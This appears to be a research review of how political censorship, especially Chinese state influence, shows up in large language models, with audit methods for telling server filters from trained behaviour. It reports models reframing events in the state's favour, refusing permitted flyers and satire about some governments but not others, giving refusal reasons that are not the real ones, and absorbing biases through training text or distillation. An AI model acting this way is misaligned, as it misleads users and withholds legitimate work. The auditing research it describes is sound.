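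To isolate the effect of censorship, the study would have to show that the gap between the scripts is larger for sensitive subjects than for nouns. Ahmed and colleagues compare the number of significant results in each group. This is a rough guide because there were more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, and larger samples make small differences easier to detect. The study doesn't report a direct test of whether the two gaps differ.

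Cultural differences are harder to rule out. The neutral nouns can reveal a general difference in how people write in the two scripts, but not one confined to politics. Many people in Taiwan have reasons to dislike the Chinese Communist Party and would criticize it even if nobody on the mainland were censored. A model trained on their writing would be more critical in Traditional Chinese, which is also what the hypothesis predicts.

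The detector has a similar weakness. The two encyclopedias differ in format and house style as well as in censorship, and so do state newspapers and the *New York Times*. The team take the detector's accuracy on news as a sign that it measures more than the differences between the encyclopedias. The news test does rule out that simple explanation, but the detector could still be recognising mainland writing in general rather than censorship.

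Ahmed and colleagues accept that they can't prove the cause without knowing the training data. They add that the cause is secondary for users, who get different answers either way. The cause matters more to developers, because removing sanitized text will help only if that text is the cause.

The study nevertheless advises developers to remove sanitized content from training data, disclose more about that data and make their models behave consistently across languages. It warns users to be careful when asking about sensitive subjects in the language of a heavily censored country. The main worry is for Chinese speakers abroad, including asylum seekers, who could be exposed through ChatGPT to the information controls they left behind.

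The study also recommends smaller models as less biased, but its results hardly support this. Across all the Chinese and English tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's smaller models each had one fewer significant result than their larger ones, while Google's had one more. The developers have since replaced all seven models.

### Adding state media to a model

Ahmed and colleagues could only observe finished models, but Waight, Yang and colleagues changed a model's training data and measured the effect in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). Knockel was not part of this team.

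They first looked for state media in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They compared its documents with newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government and with articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, shared long stretches of wording with these articles. For documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites from the training data would miss most of the copied text.

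Commercial models had probably learned from such text too. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models' completions closely matched the original for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the dataset.

The main experiment used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese. The researchers continued its pre-training on three different sets of Chinese documents to make three versions:

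- news articles that the state had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, without the ones that matched state media

They then gave each version the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the baseline model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra documents had no effect, GPT-4o should have chosen each version's answers about half the time.

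After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time. All three sets of documents made its answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. The baseline model called China an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said China was a democracy, not an autocracy, while the version trained on general web pages still called it autocratic.

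The experiment provides the causal evidence that Knockel's study lacked, because the researchers chose the training text themselves and so know what changed the answers. The matched news articles also partly address the objection about culture, since they came from the same country and period and covered similar topics but had a weaker effect.

The scripted articles also made answers to questions in Traditional Chinese more favourable to Beijing. The two scripts share many characters, so what a model learns in one carries over to the other. Because Knockel's method uses Traditional answers as the baseline, it may understate the bias.

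The 80% figure may not carry over to commercial models, because Llama was trained on the state articles last and recent training text tends to have more influence. The team got similar results when it repeated the main experiment with Llama 3.1, but the effect was weaker when it translated the instruction examples into Chinese. The experiment also tested only what happens when state propaganda is added to a model's training, not what happens when criticism is missing, although much censorship works by deletion.

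### What remains open about commercial models

For commercial models, the researchers could only compare answers. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which question had been asked in Chinese and which in English. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53%, close to chance, for questions about other subjects.

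The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their national language, the less free the press was, the more favorable models' responses about the government tended to be in that language relative to English.

These models have also been superseded, but the team repeated the comparison on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, every model still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

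State media is a plausible cause of this gap, but how much it contributes is unknown. People who write in Chinese may also view China differently from people who write in English for reasons unrelated to state control, and developers' later training may work differently in each language. The researchers say in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence the models.

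Comparing answers across languages is also a poor way to measure bias in Chinese-built models. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a small gap between Chinese and English because its English answers already strongly favoured Beijing. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* likewise found that refusals depended less on the language of the question than on whether the model came from China.

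## How an audit can tell filters from trained behaviour

A chatbot may avoid a question about Tiananmen for at least four reasons. The company may run a filter outside the model, or it may have trained the model to avoid the subject. The model may have learned from sanitized content without anyone intending the result. Or it may avoid helping a user break a local law. Downloading the model and running it on another computer removes the company's filter but leaves the other three, which are all trained behaviour.

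A filter and trained behaviour may produce much the same evasive answer, so an auditor has to change one condition at a time and see whether the answer changes.

| Cause | What an auditor would expect to see | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filter outside the model | An error, or an answer that stops or vanishes | Official app against downloaded model |
| Deliberate training | Refusals or stock phrases on subjects the state restricts, in several languages | Chinese-built against other models, on sensitive and neutral subjects |
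| Sanitized training data | A thin or slanted answer, worse where more of the text is censored | One language or script against another |
| Caution about local law | Refusals to criticise rulers in any country that punishes criticism | The same request about countries with and without such laws |

None of these comparisons is conclusive. A difference between the official app and the downloaded copy doesn't always mean a filter, because the app may add hidden instructions or run a different version of the model. If the company has not released the model's parameters, auditors have no downloaded copy to test. For such models, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between model and filter "empirically opaque".

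### Chinese-built models against others

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu made the best-known comparison by country of origin in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese-built models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five others (three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2). The questions covered events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

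When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No other model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The groups differed less clearly in accuracy, with 8% to 22% of the Chinese-built models' answers completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of the GPT models' answers. One Chinese-built model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That error could be the result of censorship or a hallucination.

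If sanitized text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, because most of the censored text is in Chinese. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese-built and other models, which shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu concluded that training data could not explain everything, and that Chinese companies were probably restricting their models to comply with the law. ChatGLM refused least of the four, perhaps because it was released before the 2023 Measures took effect, or because of its academic origins.

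The argument from language is weaker than it looks, because models carry what they learn in one language into another. Refusals are also weak evidence of the effects of web text, since models mostly learn to refuse during later training. Because Pan and Xu queried the models through developer interfaces, filters may have produced some of the refusals.

Knockel's study with Ahmed and Greenstadt emphasised training data, but it is compatible with Pan and Xu's because their conclusions concern different models. Sanitised text is one of the few ways that Chinese censorship could have reached the American models. Baidu and DeepSeek probably used such text too, but they also had to satisfy a regulator. If sanitised text has a modest effect on every model and deliberate training has a large effect on the Chinese-built ones, that would explain both studies' findings.

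A matched request can be a better control than a neutral subject. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The Chinese-built models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also tended to refuse requests to organise people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. This fits earlier research suggesting that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. The gap also appeared in open-weight models, which suggests that training is the cause, but Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effects of training from those of filters.

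Chinese-built models also vary. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and the model's answer began with "Yes".

### What is in DeepSeek-R1's weights

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025, so researchers could test it without the company's filters. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 still censors political subjects when someone runs it privately.

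The team collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that at least one of three other models treated as unsafe. This was necessary because many questions about Chinese politics are also requests for something harmful. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had refused about 83% of an existing set. The team then kept only the questions that R1 censored, which left 10,030.

That total doesn't show how often R1 censors, so the team also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions for 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that led to a mass famine.

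R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it censored. In 97% of the 10,030 censored cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused. When the team translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Persian. If the censorship came only from Chinese web text, it should be clearly weaker in English than in Chinese. R1 showed almost no difference between the two, but the team had picked questions that R1 censored in English, which raises the English rate.

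DeepSeek's V3 model offers better evidence of deliberate training. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pre-trained model as V3, so both learned from the same web text. Yet V3 censored only 13% of the 10,030 questions. Some of this difference comes from choosing questions that R1 censored, but it seems too large for that to be the full explanation, and it probably reflects R1's later training.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, audited R1 through DeepSeek's own interface, where filters could also act. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. Twelve topics produced no answer. Four returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which Spörer later encountered in financial tests, and eight returned an empty response. On another 72 topics, R1's reasoning contained words from the prompt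 but its answer contained none of them. Neither result occurred with 20 neutral topics.

The error message is good evidence of a filter. The 72 evasive answers are harder to explain. R1 may have learned to drop the subject, or software may have altered the answers after the reasoning. Running the same prompts on the downloaded model would help show which happened.

These numbers look low beside the near-total censorship in *R1dacted*. The gap more likely comes from how Qiu and colleagues counted than from which models were tested. Their keyword test passes an answer that repeats the official line as long as it names the topic. They suggest that the other team had tested smaller models trained on R1's answers, but those models hardly censored at all.

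*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead compares the models' internal activity. It identifies a feature, or recurring pattern in that activity, linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Deliberate training or sanitized training text could have produced this feature, but a filter on a server could not.

### Whether models inherit censorship

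Developers often train a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", a process called distillation. If censorship passed from teacher to student, it could reach products whose developers never wanted it.

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (2026), Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla trained an American open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to financial problems. They ran the DeepSeek model from its weights to exclude any provider's filter. They then tested both models on pairs of similar questions, such as one about Tiananmen and one about the 1980 massacre in Gwangju, South Korea. Four AI judges scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

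On 76 pairs about core political subjects, DeepSeek scored 45 points higher on the Chinese question than on the question paired with it. The student's gap was −1.4 points, and the original American model's was 0.4. The student therefore showed no sign of inherited censorship.

The three researchers work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models and stands to gain if customers stop worrying about them. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that CTGT's models don't use Chinese ones. He also notes that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't explain why the censorship failed to transfer. Staunstrup (2026), however, cited the same study in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship is leaking into American AI") as evidence that models can inherit Chinese censorship.

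Other companies profit from finding censorship. In October 2026 Interpretic AI published measurements of censorship in a Qwen model and released its own version with the censorship removed. No one had independently replicated *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) by 1 November.

There is some reason to fear that a model can inherit another model's biases through seemingly unrelated text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. A student trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that this kind of transfer results from LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Preferring an animal is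 also very different from censoring political topics. Hidden transfer also seems more likely when teacher and student share a base model, and DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models do not.

The results in *R1dacted* suggest that a few openly censored answers do far more to make a student model censor than any hidden trace in text about something else. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. But when Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. That student was a Qwen model, which may have been easy to push toward censorship. CTGT's financial examples probably contained few censored answers, so its study is weak evidence about distillation on political or general questions.

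### From refusing to reframing

An audit that counts only refusals will miss answers that are fluent and misleading. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese-built. Across 21,708 trials, the models described politically sensitive images or answered questions about the same subjects. An AI judge recorded whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. One answer described a column of tanks near Tiananmen as a "military parade".

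Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models showed the change most clearly:

| Model | Refused | Advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Counting only refusals would make Qwen seem to have become more open. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals in the study but only 4.6% of the reframed answers.

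The four models also differ in size and design, so the trend doesn't prove that Alibaba changed its policy. Official slant is also hard to judge, and three human experts often disagreed about it. The AI judge missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts flagged, so the real rates are probably higher.

Unlike Pan and Xu, Yang and colleagues found that language mattered about as much as origin. Answers advanced the official account 16% of the time in Chinese and 6% in English. The rate was 13% for Chinese-built models and 4% for the others. The studies may differ because Pan and Xu mainly counted refusals, while Yang and colleagues examined what the answers said. Even the two models built outside China became more favourable to Beijing in Chinese. This fits Knockel's hypothesis about training data, but later training could also explain it.

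Language doesn't always have this effect. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status. DeepSeek Chat gave acceptable answers to five in Traditional Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suspects propaganda aimed at foreigners, but ten questions are too few to show that.

### Caution about other countries' laws

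Some models also refuse to criticise governments that have no connection with Chinese censorship. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models came from DeepSeek and five American companies. They refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict political speech (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia) and 14% of requests about five freer ones.

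The Board sent its requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States, where none of the restrictive laws applied. Neither a Chinese filter nor sanitized Chinese text would explain why an American model refuses to criticise the king of Thailand. Google's Gemini 3 Pro responded that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch.

Models varied widely in what they refused. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king, but wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers or poems.

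Caution about local law would fit this pattern, and many AI companies tell their users to obey such laws. But the Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. It also warns that a model's stated reason for refusing is not reliable evidence of the real one. In some cases, models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same flyer about a leader in a freer country.

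### One question about Tiananmen

The audit below is an illustration with invented results. An auditor asks an imaginary open-weight chatbot from a Chinese company, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" The auditor repeats the question many times under each condition, counts the refusals and reads the answers.

| Possible result | What it would support | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
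| The app shows an error, but the downloaded model describes the killings | The app has a filter or hidden instructions | That the model is uncensored on other subjects |
| The app and the downloaded model both repeat the official account | Training put that account into the model | That the developer intended it, or that the app has no filter |
| The downloaded model mentions deaths in Traditional Chinese and English, but not in Simplified | Sanitized text influenced the model | That nobody trained it to behave this way in Simplified |
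| The model is evasive about Tiananmen but describes the Gwangju massacre fully | It avoids a Chinese subject, not massacres in general | Whether deliberate training or sanitized text is responsible |
| An American model answers fully in every language | AI companies do not all avoid the question | That Chinese regulation caused the other model's evasion |
| The model describes the killings but won't write a protest flyer against either Xi or the Thai king | It is cautious about local laws or about political campaigning | That it follows a legal rule, even if it says so |

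Censorship can have several causes at once. Suppose the app returns an error, while the downloaded model gives the same stock answer in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. The app probably has a filter, and the model has also learned the official account. The identical wording would suggest deliberate training, especially if an earlier model built on the same web text answered freely. To confirm this, the auditor would need the examples the company used in later training.
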